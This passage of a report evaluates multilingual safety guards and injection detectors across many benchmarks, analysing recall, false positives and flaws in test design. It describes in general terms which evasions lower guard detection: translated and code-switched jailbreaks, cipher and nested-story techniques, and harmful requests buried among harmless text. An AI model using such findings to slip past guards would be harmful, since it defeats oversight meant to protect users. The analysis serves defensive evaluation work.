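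Fomin's jailbreak group contains about 2,000 attacks from WildJailbreak, an English dataset, and 1,034 from a multilingual one, so the jailbreak figure is not purely English. If Fomin pooled the two datasets, Prompt Guard's recall on WildJailbreak was between about 22% (if it caught every multilingual attack) and about 74% (if it missed them all). Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect explicit overrides, which many planted instructions lack, so its result on indirect injections partly reflects how narrowly an attack is defined.

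Prompt Guard's recall of 52.7% across 11 languages is slightly higher than its 48.5% on Fomin's mostly English jailbreaks. The two collections contain different attacks, so this comparison doesn't rule out a language gap. But a recall of about 50% in Tamil or Burmese is not evidence of a gap until the guard has been tested on the same attacks in English.

Fomin's other experiments show how much the choice of dataset can matter. He trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models. The classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 when the test texts came from the same datasets as the training texts, but 0.912 when he held out one whole dataset at a time. With three other models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. The classifiers had partly learned to recognize the datasets. Another classifier identified the source of a text from the activations alone with 89%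 accuracy.

The held-out results also varied widely within English. The Llama-based classifier caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench, a 48-point gap between two English datasets of the same general kind. It caught 78.6% of WildJailbreak and 55.8% of the multilingual jailbreaks, a 23-point gap that could easily be mistaken for an effect of language. Comparing an English benchmark with a separately collected one in another language is therefore weak evidence about the effect of language. Translating one set of prompts removes this problem, which is the main argument for the method despite its flaws.

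### Equal scores that mean nothing

In *MIPIAD*, Muhtadi and Tazwar (2026) tested detectors of indirect injections in English and Bangla (Bengali). They used templates from BIPIA, an English benchmark, to insert attacks into emails, tables, code and other material, and translated both the attacks and the surrounding text with Meta's NLLB-200. The detectors were trained on both languages, but the test attacks came from categories absent from the training data. They compared the languages using a parity score, defined as 1 minus the absolute difference between the English and Bangla F1 scores.

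One of the detectors, an English-only DeBERTa, had a nearly perfect parity score of 0.998, but its AUC was 0.52, which is close to chance. Its recall was 100%, and its precision and accuracy were both 71.4%, which is only possible if it flagged every text in the test. Attacks must therefore have made up 71.4% of the test set, or five for every two harmless texts, although the paper gives a ratio of about ten to one.

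With this share, the false-positive rates of the other detectors can be worked out from their precision and recall:

| Detector | Parity | Recall | False-positive rate (calculated) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 0.999 | 98.6% | 93% | 0.80 |
| DeBERTa, English only | 0.998 | 100% | 100% | 0.52 |
| mBERT | 0.996 | 94.6% | 62% | 0.85 |
| Hybrid of a language model and word statistics | 0.948 | 89.2% | 11% | 0.93 |

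The hybrid, which the researchers built, is the only detector in the table that an operator might consider using, and it has the largest gap between the two languages, about 5 points of F1. The detectors with almost no gap mostly achieve this by flagging nearly everything. Muhtadi and Tazwar warn that a model that fails equally in both languages gets a perfect parity score. The score also doesn't show which language did worse.

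Fomin tested a published injection detector from Deepset, which caught at least 96% of attacks in every category but also flagged 82.4% of harmless texts. If it were tested on translated attacks and only recall were reported, it would probably look excellent in any language.

Another reason to be careful with the Bangla results is that a classifier using only short character sequences reached an F1 of 0.77. Muhtadi and Tazwar take this as a sign that their synthetic texts carry telltale traces, which they say machine translation can also leave. Attacks that a Bangla speaker wrote from scratch might be harder to detect.

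### Translating only the user's request

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) isolated the effect of language more strictly. It studied guards that read the user's request, the record of what the agent has done so far and the agent's proposed next action, and check that action before the agent carries it out. The researchers took 1,220 labelled steps from simulated office and banking tasks, 352 of them unsafe, and translated only the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. Everything else, including the proposed action and any injected instructions, stayed in English, so translation could not damage an attack or change a label.

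They also measured how often verdicts change for reasons other than language. As a placebo, they added a trailing space to the request and collapsed double spaces. This changed 4.5% of the verdicts of TS-Guard, a guard trained for agents, and 12.7% of those of the language model gpt-oss-120b. They also reworded the requests in English in six ways, from adding typing errors to using very polite phrasing. In general-purpose models, rewording changed verdicts at most 1.4 percentage points more often than the placebo did. Translation had a larger effect than rewording on every guard that reacted at all.

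The table shows five of the 19 guards. The first number is the guard's score with the English request, and the others are changes in percentage points.

| Guard and measure | English | German | French | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B, recall | 54.0% | −3.1 | −4.5 | −4.3 | −3.7 | −7.4 |
| Safiron 8B, recall | 41.2% | −0.6 | −1.4 | −3.4 | −2.8 | −3.1 |
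| Nemotron 3.5 30B, false positives | 33.8% | +4.7 | +0.1 | +4.1 | −0.8 | +5.0 |
| ShieldAgent 7B, false positives | 43.8% | −7.6 | −5.4 | −3.8 | −5.3 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, recall | 97.7% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All significant losses of recall occurred in guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless actions instead. Among the nine guards below 13 billion parameters, the share of verdicts that changed exceeded the placebo rate by 1.5 (French) to 4.4 (Amharic) percentage points. Amharic was also the only language in a non-Latin script, so the test can't separate the effects of script and scarce data.

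These losses are much smaller than those in tests that translate the attack itself. This is not surprising, because the evidence of an attack was still in English. When the researchers reran Gemini with the request removed, it returned the same verdict on every step. Its stability across languages therefore does not show how well it would judge an injection written in Amharic.

A few requests account for much of the average effect. With one request for a hotel recommendation, TS-Guard blocked 12% of the agent's steps when the request was in English and 92% when it was in Turkish. The 1,220 steps come from only 58 requests, and the researchers say their confidence intervals are probably too narrow. They also suspect that some guards react to the mismatch between a translated request and the agent's English restatement of the task. The same mismatch would occur whenever an agent reasons in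 English for a user who writes in another language.

### Llama Guard in Southeast Asian languages

The largest translated test of content-safety guards is in *SEALGuard* (Shan, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which used Google Translate to put English prompts into Chinese, Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Burmese and Tagalog. Including the English originals, the test set has 169,433 safe prompts, 80,601 unsafe ones and 16,410 jailbreaks. The table shows recall.

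| Guard | Unsafe prompts, English | Unsafe prompts, nine other languages | Jailbreaks, all ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.8% | 49.6% | 41.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 59.7% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 45% | 45% | 45% |

The first two columns give recall on the same prompts in English and in translation. Llama Guard 3 8B and OpenAI Moderation have almost the same recall in English, but the gap between English and the other languages is 9 points for one and 30 for the other. An operator who compared only their English recall would miss this difference.

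The 9-point gap is an average over very different languages. Meta supports Thai, and the guard also did well in Vietnamese and Indonesian in Meta's own tests. If the guard lost nothing in those three languages, Chinese or Malay, it must have lost an average of about 21 points in Khmer, Lao, Burmese and Tagalog.

Shan and colleagues also compare the third column with the first and conclude that multilingual jailbreaks reduce Llama Guard's recall by 18 points. However, the two sets of prompts differ in more than language. The English prompts are plain harmful requests from one dataset. The jailbreaks started as requests from four other datasets, which the researchers rewrote with nine jailbreak techniques and then translated, and a tenth of them are still in English. Between the second and third columns, where the mix of languages is roughly the same, recall falls by about 9 points. Roughly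 half of the 18 points therefore seems to come from the different attacks rather than the language. A direct measurement would require the guard's recall on the English jailbreaks alone, which Shan and colleagues do not report.

Translation may have garbled some of the jailbreaks. One of the nine techniques replaces letters according to a cipher, and another translates the request into Zulu. It is unclear how a translation program handles text that is no longer in English. If the result is gibberish, a guard that lets it through still counts as having missed an attack. Llama Guard 3 8B caught fewer than 30% of the Zulu jailbreaks, but also fewer than 30% of those that put the request inside nested stories or programming tasks.

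The smaller Llama Guard 3 1B seems to be the most robust of the three, with the same recall in every column. Its precision over the whole test, however, is only 36%. Unsafe prompts and jailbreaks together make up 97,011 of the 266,444 prompts, which is also 36%. Suppose that a guard ignores the content and flags a fixed share *f* of all texts, and that a share *a* of the texts are attacks. Its precision is then

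*af* / (*af* + (1 − *a*)*f*) = *a*

The precision of random flagging therefore equals the share of attacks, whatever the value of *f*. A guard that flagged 45% of all prompts at random would have a recall of 45% in every language and a precision of 36%, which matches these results. The 1B model must have flagged about 46% of the safe prompts. By the same calculation, the 8B model flagged about 1% of them.

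This is hard to reconcile with the 9.0% false-positive rate that Meta's model card gives for the 1B model in English. Different test prompts could explain part of the difference but are unlikely to explain a fall to chance level. An error in how the researchers formatted the input or read the output seems more likely. In either case, the steady 45% is not evidence that the smaller guard works better in other languages.

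### The same guard on four benchmarks

Kumar and colleagues compared guards on four public benchmarks that have both English and multilingual versions. XSafety and MultiJail contain prompts meant to draw harmful answers from language models, RTP-LX contains toxic text, and the fourth benchmark is a moderation dataset from OpenAI. The OpenAI dataset is the only one that Kumar and colleagues say was translated with Google Translate. The table gives F1 scores in percent, first for English and then for the other languages.

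| Guard | XSafety | MultiJail | OpenAI's moderation dataset | RTP-LX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 54 → 22 | 78 → 62 | 76 → 73 | 39 → 35 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 61 → 26 | 80 → 78 | 79 → 74 | 49 → 45 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 67 → 35 | 91 → 80 | 71 → 59 | 84 → 83 |
| MD-Judge | 69 → 17 | 91 → 38 | 80 → 61 | 85 → 39 |
| DuoGuard | 61 → 26 | 89 → 42 | 71 → 49 | 92 → 50 |
| OpenAI Omni Moderation | 58 → 22 | 83 → 67 | 74 → 68 | 88 → 74 |
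| Google Moderation | 50 → 42 | 83 → 81 | 60 → 54 | 90 → 83 |
| PolyGuard (Qwen2.5) | 72 → 35 | 94 → 86 | 74 → 70 | 91 → 83 |

Llama Guard 3 loses 35 points on XSafety and 2 on MultiJail. A lack of data in the tested languages probably does not explain the difference, because MultiJail includes Swahili, which Meta does not support.

PolyGuard, which Kumar and colleagues trained on 17 languages, loses 5 to 8 points on the other three benchmarks but 37 on XSafety. If its real language gap is about the same across the benchmarks, about 30 of those 37 points come from something specific to XSafety. Llama Guard 3 loses no more than PolyGuard on XSafety, so its loss there is weak evidence that it has a special problem with other languages. The estimate is rough because XSafety may include languages in which PolyGuard is unusually weak, but no guard in the table scores above 42 on the multilingual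 part.

The labels may be one cause of the lower F1 scores outside English. Some prompts in XSafety and MultiJail are harmless in themselves but might lead a model to a harmful answer. Kumar and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o decide which prompts were unsafe, and F1 depends on the share it marked. A guard with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate has an F1 of 84% if half the prompts are unsafe, but only 59% if a tenth are. If GPT-4o marked fewer prompts as unsafe outside English, every guard's F1 would have fallen even if the guards had the same recall and false-positive rate. Kumar and colleagues do not report the share marked unsafe in each language. They repeated the labelling with a different instruction to GPT-4o, and Llama Guard 3 still fell from 58 to 27, so the wording of the instruction is not the cause. They also point out that XSafety's prompts are short, which may explain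 why PolyGuard, trained on longer texts, does worse there than Google's service, but not why the English versions are so much easier.

Comparing guards with one another on a single benchmark is safer, because they all face the same texts and labels. On MultiJail in English, MD-Judge is 11 points ahead of Llama Guard 3. In the other languages it is 40 points behind. DuoGuard's lead turns into a deficit in the same way. Label problems would not easily produce such reversals. They show that some guards really do lose much more than others outside English, and that an English ranking can be the wrong way round for other users. (On the multilingual part of RTP-LX, Aegis-Defensive, Google Moderation and PolyGuard all have an F1 of exactly 83.21, which looks more like a copying error than a coincidence.)

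Guards can also catch more harmful prompts in another language than in English. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares five guards on the Russian and English parts of Aya Red-teaming, a set of harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B, which does not support Russian, caught 69.6% in Russian and 62.3% in English. Three other guards also did better in Russian, by 2 to 6 points, so the Russian prompts may be easier. WildGuard caught 90.9% in English but only 73.6% in Russian. Because most guards did better on the Russian prompts, this 17-point drop probably understates WildGuard's weakness in Russian.

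## Tests built from local laws and local situations

A translated test contains only harms that someone first described in English, and its wording comes from a translation program. In 2026 three research groups published tests built from local material instead: situations in African countries, rules of conduct for African users, and the text of AI laws. All three tests are for content-safety guards, and none of the groups tested an injection detector such as Prompt Guard.

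### How translation distorts a score

*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks published since 2019, 27 about safety and ten about general ability. Speakers of the language wrote or supplied all the text in only eight of the 37. Most of the others mix original, translated and synthetic text. Seven of the 27 safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten general ability benchmarks. Mustafa and Wu also rated each benchmark's design from 0 to 2 on nine criteria, but these ratings are rough because a second rater gave the same score only 51% of the time.

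Harmful text is hard to translate with a language model because the model may not translate it faithfully. ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe passages for the SafetyBench benchmark and altered others, so SafetyBench switched to a commercial translation service. Ordinary translation errors are also common in some languages. LinguaSafe found errors in 71% of its Bengali machine translations and 36% of its Malay ones. After a language model rewrote the translations and people corrected them, these rates fell to 12% and 3%.

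Such errors can produce a language gap where none exists. Suppose a guard catches a share *r* of attacks in both languages, and translation turns a share *e* of the attacks into harmless or meaningless text. The guard correctly lets that text through, but the researchers still count it as a set of missed attacks:

measured recall = *r*(1 − *e*)

If *r* is 80% and *e* is 12%, measured recall is about 70%, so the guard appears to lose 10 points. Many translation errors leave an attack intact, so *e* is usually lower than the translation error rate. Kumar and colleagues found that translation preserved the labels almost perfectly, but they didn't check any low-resource languages.

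Using one model for several tasks in a test can also bias the results. Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated their requests with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was also one of the guards they tested. Its verdicts hardly changed between languages. This may be partly because the translations used its own phrasing, although the researchers consider that unlikely.

Even a perfectly translated English test omits harms that the original didn't cover. IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark, adds seven local categories, including regional separatism and misrepresentation of Pancasila, the state philosophy. None of the seven is in Llama Guard's list. Whether a guard should enforce such categories is as much a political question as a technical one, because what one country treats as dangerous separatism may be lawful speech in another.

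### Ten African languages with matched English prompts

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), published in October, is the largest of the African tests. It covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. The researchers drew up ten harm categories from existing benchmarks, company policies and African work on AI policy. For each category, they used the language model Grok 3 to write situations set in particular countries. They chose Grok because other models had too little information about current events there or refused to write about sensitive subjects. Three people from the relevant country then judged whether each situation was plausible and culturally authentic. They accepted about 85% of the situations in Wolof and nearly all of those in the other languages.

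For each situation, Grok wrote two safe and two unsafe prompts in English. In one situation, fraudsters pose as an aid agency for refugees in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. One safe prompt is a question about how to register a charity there, and one unsafe prompt is a request for help with the fraud. A guard that classifies prompts by topic alone will misclassify one of the two.

Three native speakers labelled each English prompt. The researchers translated the prompts with Google Translate, and the annotators checked that the translations kept the meaning and had faulty ones corrected. A Hausa prompt therefore has the same label as its English original. The annotators agreed unanimously on 98.8% of the safe and unsafe labels after the researchers asked teams with low agreement to look again. The final labels are consistent, but the prompts may still have been hard to judge. The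 test set has 9,940 African-language prompts, about 1,000 per language, each with its English version.

Nearly half of the guard models scored 53.1% or less on the African-language prompts. Google's ShieldGemma 9B scored 53.1%, higher than the 27-billion-parameter version. These are weighted F1 scores, which average the F1 for unsafe prompts and the F1 for safe prompts in proportion to the number of each. The table uses invented guards to show what a score of 53% can mean when half the prompts are unsafe.

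| Invented guard | Unsafe prompts flagged | Safe prompts flagged | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rarely flags anything | 22% | 2% | 53% |
| Flags almost everything | 98% | 78% | 53% |

The last two guards have the same score but need opposite corrections. Azime and colleagues found both kinds of error among real guards. The Llama Guard models and WildGuard mostly missed harmful prompts, while the other guards, including ShieldGemma, PolyGuard and DynaGuard (which applies rules supplied by its operator), tended to flag safe ones. Lowering the threshold for flagging a prompt might recover some of the first group's misses, but it would only add false alarms in the second.

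WildGuard has missed harm in other local tests too. Mustafa and Wu cite RabakBench, a test built in Singapore, on which WildGuard had an F1 of 78.9% in Singlish, the local English-based creole, and 2.3% in Tamil. Unless the test contained very few harmful texts, an F1 this low means WildGuard caught almost none of the harmful Tamil texts.

AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a general-purpose language model adapted to African languages, scored 90.6% on the African-language prompts, which shows that a model can read them. Most commercial models also did well, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points lower than in English.

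Guards that were better at recognizing unsafe intent often had larger gaps between English and the African languages. A guard that does little better than chance in English has little room to do worse in Hausa, so its gap will be small. The detectors in MIPIAD that flagged nearly everything had tiny gaps between English and Bangla for a similar reason. The larger gaps therefore don't show that better guards are more fragile.

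The absolute scores may understate some guards' abilities. Azime and colleagues averaged each guard's results over the same five instructions, except that they gave paid models only one to save money. Llama Guard was trained on Meta's own format, which includes a list of categories in the input, so a different format could weaken its performance in every language, including English. This affects the comparison between languages less, because both versions of a prompt came with the same instructions.

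The models also had to sort prompts into the ten categories. No guard averaged more than 33% F1 on the African-language prompts, and the best commercial models reached 54%. No model scored above 17% on "ethical and moral risk", which covers manipulation and deception that may be legal. Such low scores across all models suggest that the category is hard to tell apart from similar ones, and that poor understanding of languages such as Twi or Wolof is only part of the problem.

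### A small guard trained on the same data

Azime and colleagues then trained their own guard from AfroXLMR, a multilingual encoder adapted to African languages. It has 270 million parameters, about a thirtieth as many as ShieldGemma 9B. They trained it on the African-language prompts, their English versions and a larger English-only set about situations in 40 countries. They report that it is competitive with ShieldGemma 9B and other much larger models at separating safe from unsafe prompts and at naming the category. It did better in English than in the African languages.

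This is encouraging for operators with little computing power, but the comparison favours the new guard because Grok wrote the test situations from the same templates as the training data, even though the situations themselves were new to the guard. In the published Swahili example, the safe prompt is a short question and the unsafe one is a long, detailed order. If that pattern is common, a classifier can learn to recognize unsafe prompts by their style without understanding much of their content. Fomin's experiments with held-out datasets showed how much such cues can inflate a score. A fairer test would use harmful prompts written by Hausa or Zulu speakers.

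### Translating the rules as well as the conversation

An operator who wants a guard to respect local norms can give it written rules. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guards can apply such rules in ten African languages. It started from questions that health workers, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries had written to provoke bad answers. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for a chatbot. Two other language models then wrote a conversation in which the chatbot follows all the rules and another in which it breaks at least one.

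The researchers translated rules and conversations with Google Translate. A language model scored each translation, and a pair stayed in the test only if both the rule and the conversation scored above 70%. The researchers chose this cut-off after one native speaker each of Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo read 20 pairs. The rules scored much lower than the conversations. Igbo conversations averaged 92%, but Igbo rules averaged 43%, and only 98 of 388 Igbo pairs stayed in the test. Tumbuka, a language of Malawi, scored almost zero on both and was excluded. No Tumbuka speaker took part, so it is unclear whether the translations were useless or the scoring model did not work for Tumbuka.

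The table gives F1 in percent for three combinations of languages.

| Guard | Rules and conversation in English | English rules, African-language conversation | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
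| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

Language explains only part of Llama Guard 3's poor result. It loses 13 points between the first column and the last, but its English score is already low. Meta trained it to apply a fixed list of harms, which doesn't cover every rule a chatbot can break, such as one about how to discuss a religious custom. The last two guards in the table are OpenAI's and, like DynaGuard, apply rules supplied by the operator. They score far higher than Llama Guard 3 in English but still lose many points in African languages.

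PolyGuard seems to hold up best, with slightly higher scores in African languages than in English, but a guard that flagged everything would score higher. Each question yields one good and one bad conversation, so roughly half of the test should be violations, and flagging everything would score about 67%. PolyGuard stays below that in all three columns, and CultureGuard, the research name of NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard, ends up level with it. Abdullahi and colleagues also found that these two guards missed more violations in English than in the other settings. The guards evidently flag more when the text is in an African language, which raises recall whether or not they understand it.

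The second and third columns differ only in the language of the rules. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard loses almost 30 points when the rules are translated, more than it loses when the conversation is translated. The smaller version loses about 7 points, and DynaGuard gains nearly 8. Poor translations of the rules that passed the filtering may partly explain the losses. Operators can avoid the problem by keeping the rules in English, and should at least test both versions before deploying translated rules.

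When everything was in the local language, the average error rate across several models ranged from 24% in Swahili to 44% in Nyanja. Only 39 Nyanja pairs passed the filter, so the 44% could easily be off by 15 points in either direction.

### Rules taken from AI laws

The tests of African situations and rules still relied on English, but *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids translation. It draws on 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines on AI. GPT-5 extracted rules from each article in its original language, and language models then wrote requests and responses in the target language that obey or break these rules. The test has 13 language settings: Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, English, French, Canadian French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish.

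The requests come in three sets of increasing difficulty. Plain requests break a rule fairly openly, and each has a safe counterpart with similar wording. Disguised requests hide the violation in professional or bureaucratic language. The third set consists of the disguised requests with added text meant to make a guard call them safe. The responses are borderline answers to the disguised requests. Five language models, each given the relevant rule, labelled every text, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed.

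The table gives the results for Meta's guards, averaged over all languages.

| Guard | Texts | F1 | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Plain requests | 0.48 | 46% | 46% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Disguised requests | 0.47 | 47% | 45% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Responses | 0.45 | 45% | 45% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Plain requests | 0.50 | 34% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Disguised requests | 0.06 | 3% | 1% |
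| Llama Guard 3 8B | Responses | 0.10 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Plain requests | 0.45 | 30% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Disguised requests | 0.27 | 16% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Responses | 0.05 | 3% | 13% |

On plain requests the three guards have nearly the same F1, but they make different errors. The 8B and 12B models catch about a third of the requests that are violations and rarely flag safe ones. The 1B model flags just under half of all requests, whether or not they are violations. Shan and colleagues measured the same behaviour on translated prompts in Southeast Asian languages. An error in how they ran the model seemed the most likely explanation, but that is less plausible now that a second group has found the same behaviour, although both groups may have made the same error. Meta's own tests did not show this behaviour.

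Llama Guard 4 flags safe responses about four times as often as violating ones. The safe responses engage with the request before steering away from it, while the violating ones avoid blunt language. The guard may be reacting to words that are more common in the safe responses.

Unfamiliar rules explain Llama Guard's 3% recall better than language does. All 13 settings use languages with plenty of digital text, and seven use a language that Meta supports. Many of the rules, such as the German ones on conformity marks and human oversight of AI systems, have no counterpart in Llama Guard's categories. If a user asks how to skip a required check before releasing a product, Llama Guard can correctly classify the request as safe under Meta's categories and still be scored as missing a violation. Zhao and colleagues did not give Llama Guard the rules, but they did give them to the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard,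 which caught 94% of the violations among plain requests and 72% among disguised ones.

The researchers' own guard, BabelGuard-7B, gives more direct evidence. After training on the benchmark's rules, it had an F1 of 0.96 on plain English requests and between 0.95 and 0.99 in the other settings, so the languages themselves were evidently not an obstacle for a guard trained on the rules. When the researchers left a tenth of the rules out of its training, its F1 on plain requests about those rules was 0.72, and it rose to 0.83 when the request came with the relevant rule. Llama Guard 3 8B also does much better on older multilingual benchmarks with familiar kinds of harm, where its F1 averages 0.60.

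People also found some of these texts hard to judge. Zhao and colleagues paid native speakers to label samples and showed them the rule to apply. Individual annotators agreed with the benchmark's label 88% of the time on plain requests but only 73% on responses. A guard's low score on responses therefore partly reflects doubtful labels.

### Original texts or matched texts

Texts written directly in each language avoid translation errors, but they have no English version to compare them with. In the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, the Turkish part is based on ten rules from a draft bill and the Chinese part on 157 rules from five documents. If a guard did worse in one language, the difference in rules could be the reason. Mustafa and Wu give a similar example from a shared task on hate speech, in which the best system scored higher in Bodo, a low-resource language of India, than in English.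 The Bodo annotators agreed with one another far more often than the English ones, so the Bodo labels were probably cleaner.

Azime and colleagues kept the comparison with English by translating their test and having people correct the translations. Their test can therefore show that a guard misses a local fraud in Yoruba that it catches in English. The benchmark by Zhao and colleagues cannot show this, but it can show that a guard does not recognise a local offence in any language. More multilingual training data would help with the first failure, while the second requires new categories or rules that the guard can read.

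Local tests also need safe texts about local matters, because a guard may wrongly flag a text that mentions an unfamiliar place name or custom. All three new tests include safe texts. Only five of the 27 safety benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's review systematically measure false alarms or needless refusals.

These results are weak evidence about injection detectors, which look for attempts to override instructions, whatever the subject. The text that Zhao and colleagues added to their hardest requests comes closest to an injection because it is meant to steer the guard's verdict, but the underlying requests are still harmful by subject. More suitable material for jailbreaks now exists in the *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, backed by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. It contains 4,216 verified attacks, in African languages and mixtures of languages, from more than 42,000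 submitted to a public contest. As tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* points out, the published material includes no failure rates for any AI system, so it is not yet known how many of these attacks a guard would catch.

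## Tests on mixed-language and transliterated text

A fully translated attack is written in one language and its usual script, which may appear in a guard's training text. A code-switched message can consist entirely of words from that text, but in combinations that are rare there. Transliteration keeps a word's sounds but changes its letters, so the tokenizer produces different tokens and the guard may not recognize the word. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) describes both problems for mBERT, an early multilingual encoder. Its developers pretrained it on single-language text in standard scripts, which included nothing resembling transliterated Hindi.

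Romanized text, which is written in Latin letters instead of the language's own script, often has no fixed spelling. A survey in *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (2026) collected 19 answers for the Algerian word for "fever", in nine spellings, some starting with "h" and others with the digit 7. But all 20 answers for the word for "I" were spelled the same way.

Many bilingual people write like this every day, almost always harmlessly, so false positives matter as much as misses.

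### English attacks with other languages mixed in

Kumar and colleagues tested their guards on two sets of code-switched prompts. The first, CSRT, consists of MultiJail prompts that GPT-4 rewrote by combining versions in up to ten languages. The second comes from *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (2024), which took English prompts from the Aegis safety dataset and used GPT-3.5 to replace selected words in each with words from another language. The table gives F1 in percent.

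| Guard | CSRT, English | CSRT, mixed | Aegis, English | Aegis, translated | Aegis, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 78 | 66 | 61 | 52 | 59 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 80 | 80 | 67 | 62 | 67 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 91 | 81 | 84 | 75 | 80 |
| MD-Judge | 91 | 50 | 83 | 43 | 74 |
| DuoGuard | 89 | 53 | 83 | 59 | 73 |
| Perspective API | 54 | 33 | 31 | 26 | 27 |
| OpenAI Omni Moderation | 83 | 74 | 73 | 64 | 68 |
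| Google Moderation | 83 | 82 | 75 | 74 | 73 |
| PolyGuard (Qwen2.5) | 94 | 89 | 88 | 83 | 85 |
| PolyGuard (Ministral) | 95 | 90 | 87 | 81 | 84 |
| PolyGuard Smol | 94 | 84 | 85 | 73 | 80 |

(In the published table, two of DuoGuard's CSRT figures seem to have swapped columns. The order here matches its scores elsewhere in the paper.)

Kumar and colleagues report that code-switching considerably weakened every guard except Llama Guard 3 on CSRT. Google's service lost only one point, so it is arguably an exception too. All three versions of PolyGuard score higher on the mixed prompts than Llama Guard 3 does in English, so Llama Guard 3 is not the best choice for mixed text despite its stability.

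Full translation lowers the scores of most of these guards more than mixing does. On Aegis, every guard except Google's does better on the mixed prompts than on the translated ones, MD-Judge by 32 points, probably because much of each mixed prompt is still in English. The pattern is weaker on CSRT. MD-Judge scored 38% on the translated MultiJail prompts and 50% on the mixed ones, and DuoGuard scored 42% and 53%. Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, did better on the translated prompts (45%) than on the mixed ones (33%). GPT-4o again supplied the labels for CSRT, so differences of a few points may not mean much.

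Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025), in *MrGuard*, considered a mixture of ten languages unrealistic and combined English with only one other language per prompt. They rewrote prompts from MultiJail and XSafety in this way and tested their own guard, MrGuard, against five others. They treated every prompt as unsafe, which makes false positives impossible and precision 100%. F1 then depends only on recall (*R*):

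F1 = 2*R* / (1 + *R*), so *R* = F1 / (2 − F1)

The table gives the published F1 scores in English and in mixed text, and the recall calculated from them. The recall for mixed text is approximate because the published scores are averages over several languages.

| Guard | MultiJail, F1 | MultiJail, recall | XSafety, F1 | XSafety, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | 98.2 → 96.7 | 97% → 94% | 92.7 → 91.5 | 86% → 84% |
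| GuardReasoner | 95.4 → 93.0 | 91% → 87% | 86.0 → 84.4 | 75% → 73% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80.7 → 77.1 | 68% → 63% | 64.5 → 61.1 | 48% → 44% |
| WildGuard | 95.2 → 81.8 | 91% → 69% | 91.4 → 84.4 | 84% → 73% |
| DuoGuard | 90.6 → 71.2 | 83% → 55% | 75.7 → 70.2 | 61% → 54% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.7 → 45.6 | 77% → 30% | 66.2 → 39.3 | 49% → 24% |

The F1 scores make the losses look smaller than they are. WildGuard's F1 on MultiJail falls by 13 points, but its recall falls by 22.

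GuardReasoner and Aegis 2.0 are both versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained only on English data, but GuardReasoner loses 4 points of recall on MultiJail while Aegis 2.0 loses 47. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and Yang and colleagues credit reasoning with making guards more robust. However, the test has no harmless prompts, so GuardReasoner may just flag more prompts of every kind, including harmless ones.

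This test also suggests that mixing languages reduces a guard model's accuracy less than translating the whole prompt does. WildGuard's F1 is 82% on the mixed prompts, compared with an average of 63% on the ordinary MultiJail prompts in seven languages, including English.

Yang and colleagues also put harmful requests between harmless questions in Vietnamese. Average F1 on MultiJail fell from 77% to 9% for Llama Guard 3, from 63% to 46% for WildGuard and from 97% to 92% for MrGuard. Llama Guard 3's drop corresponds to a fall in recall from about 63% to 5%. At least for Llama Guard 3, the loss was much larger than from code-switching within a sentence. This matters for agents because an indirect injection is also a small piece of text inside harmless material. But the researchers did not repeat the test with the harmless questions in English, so the extra text may have lowered the scores regardless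 of its language.

### Prompts that people mixed themselves

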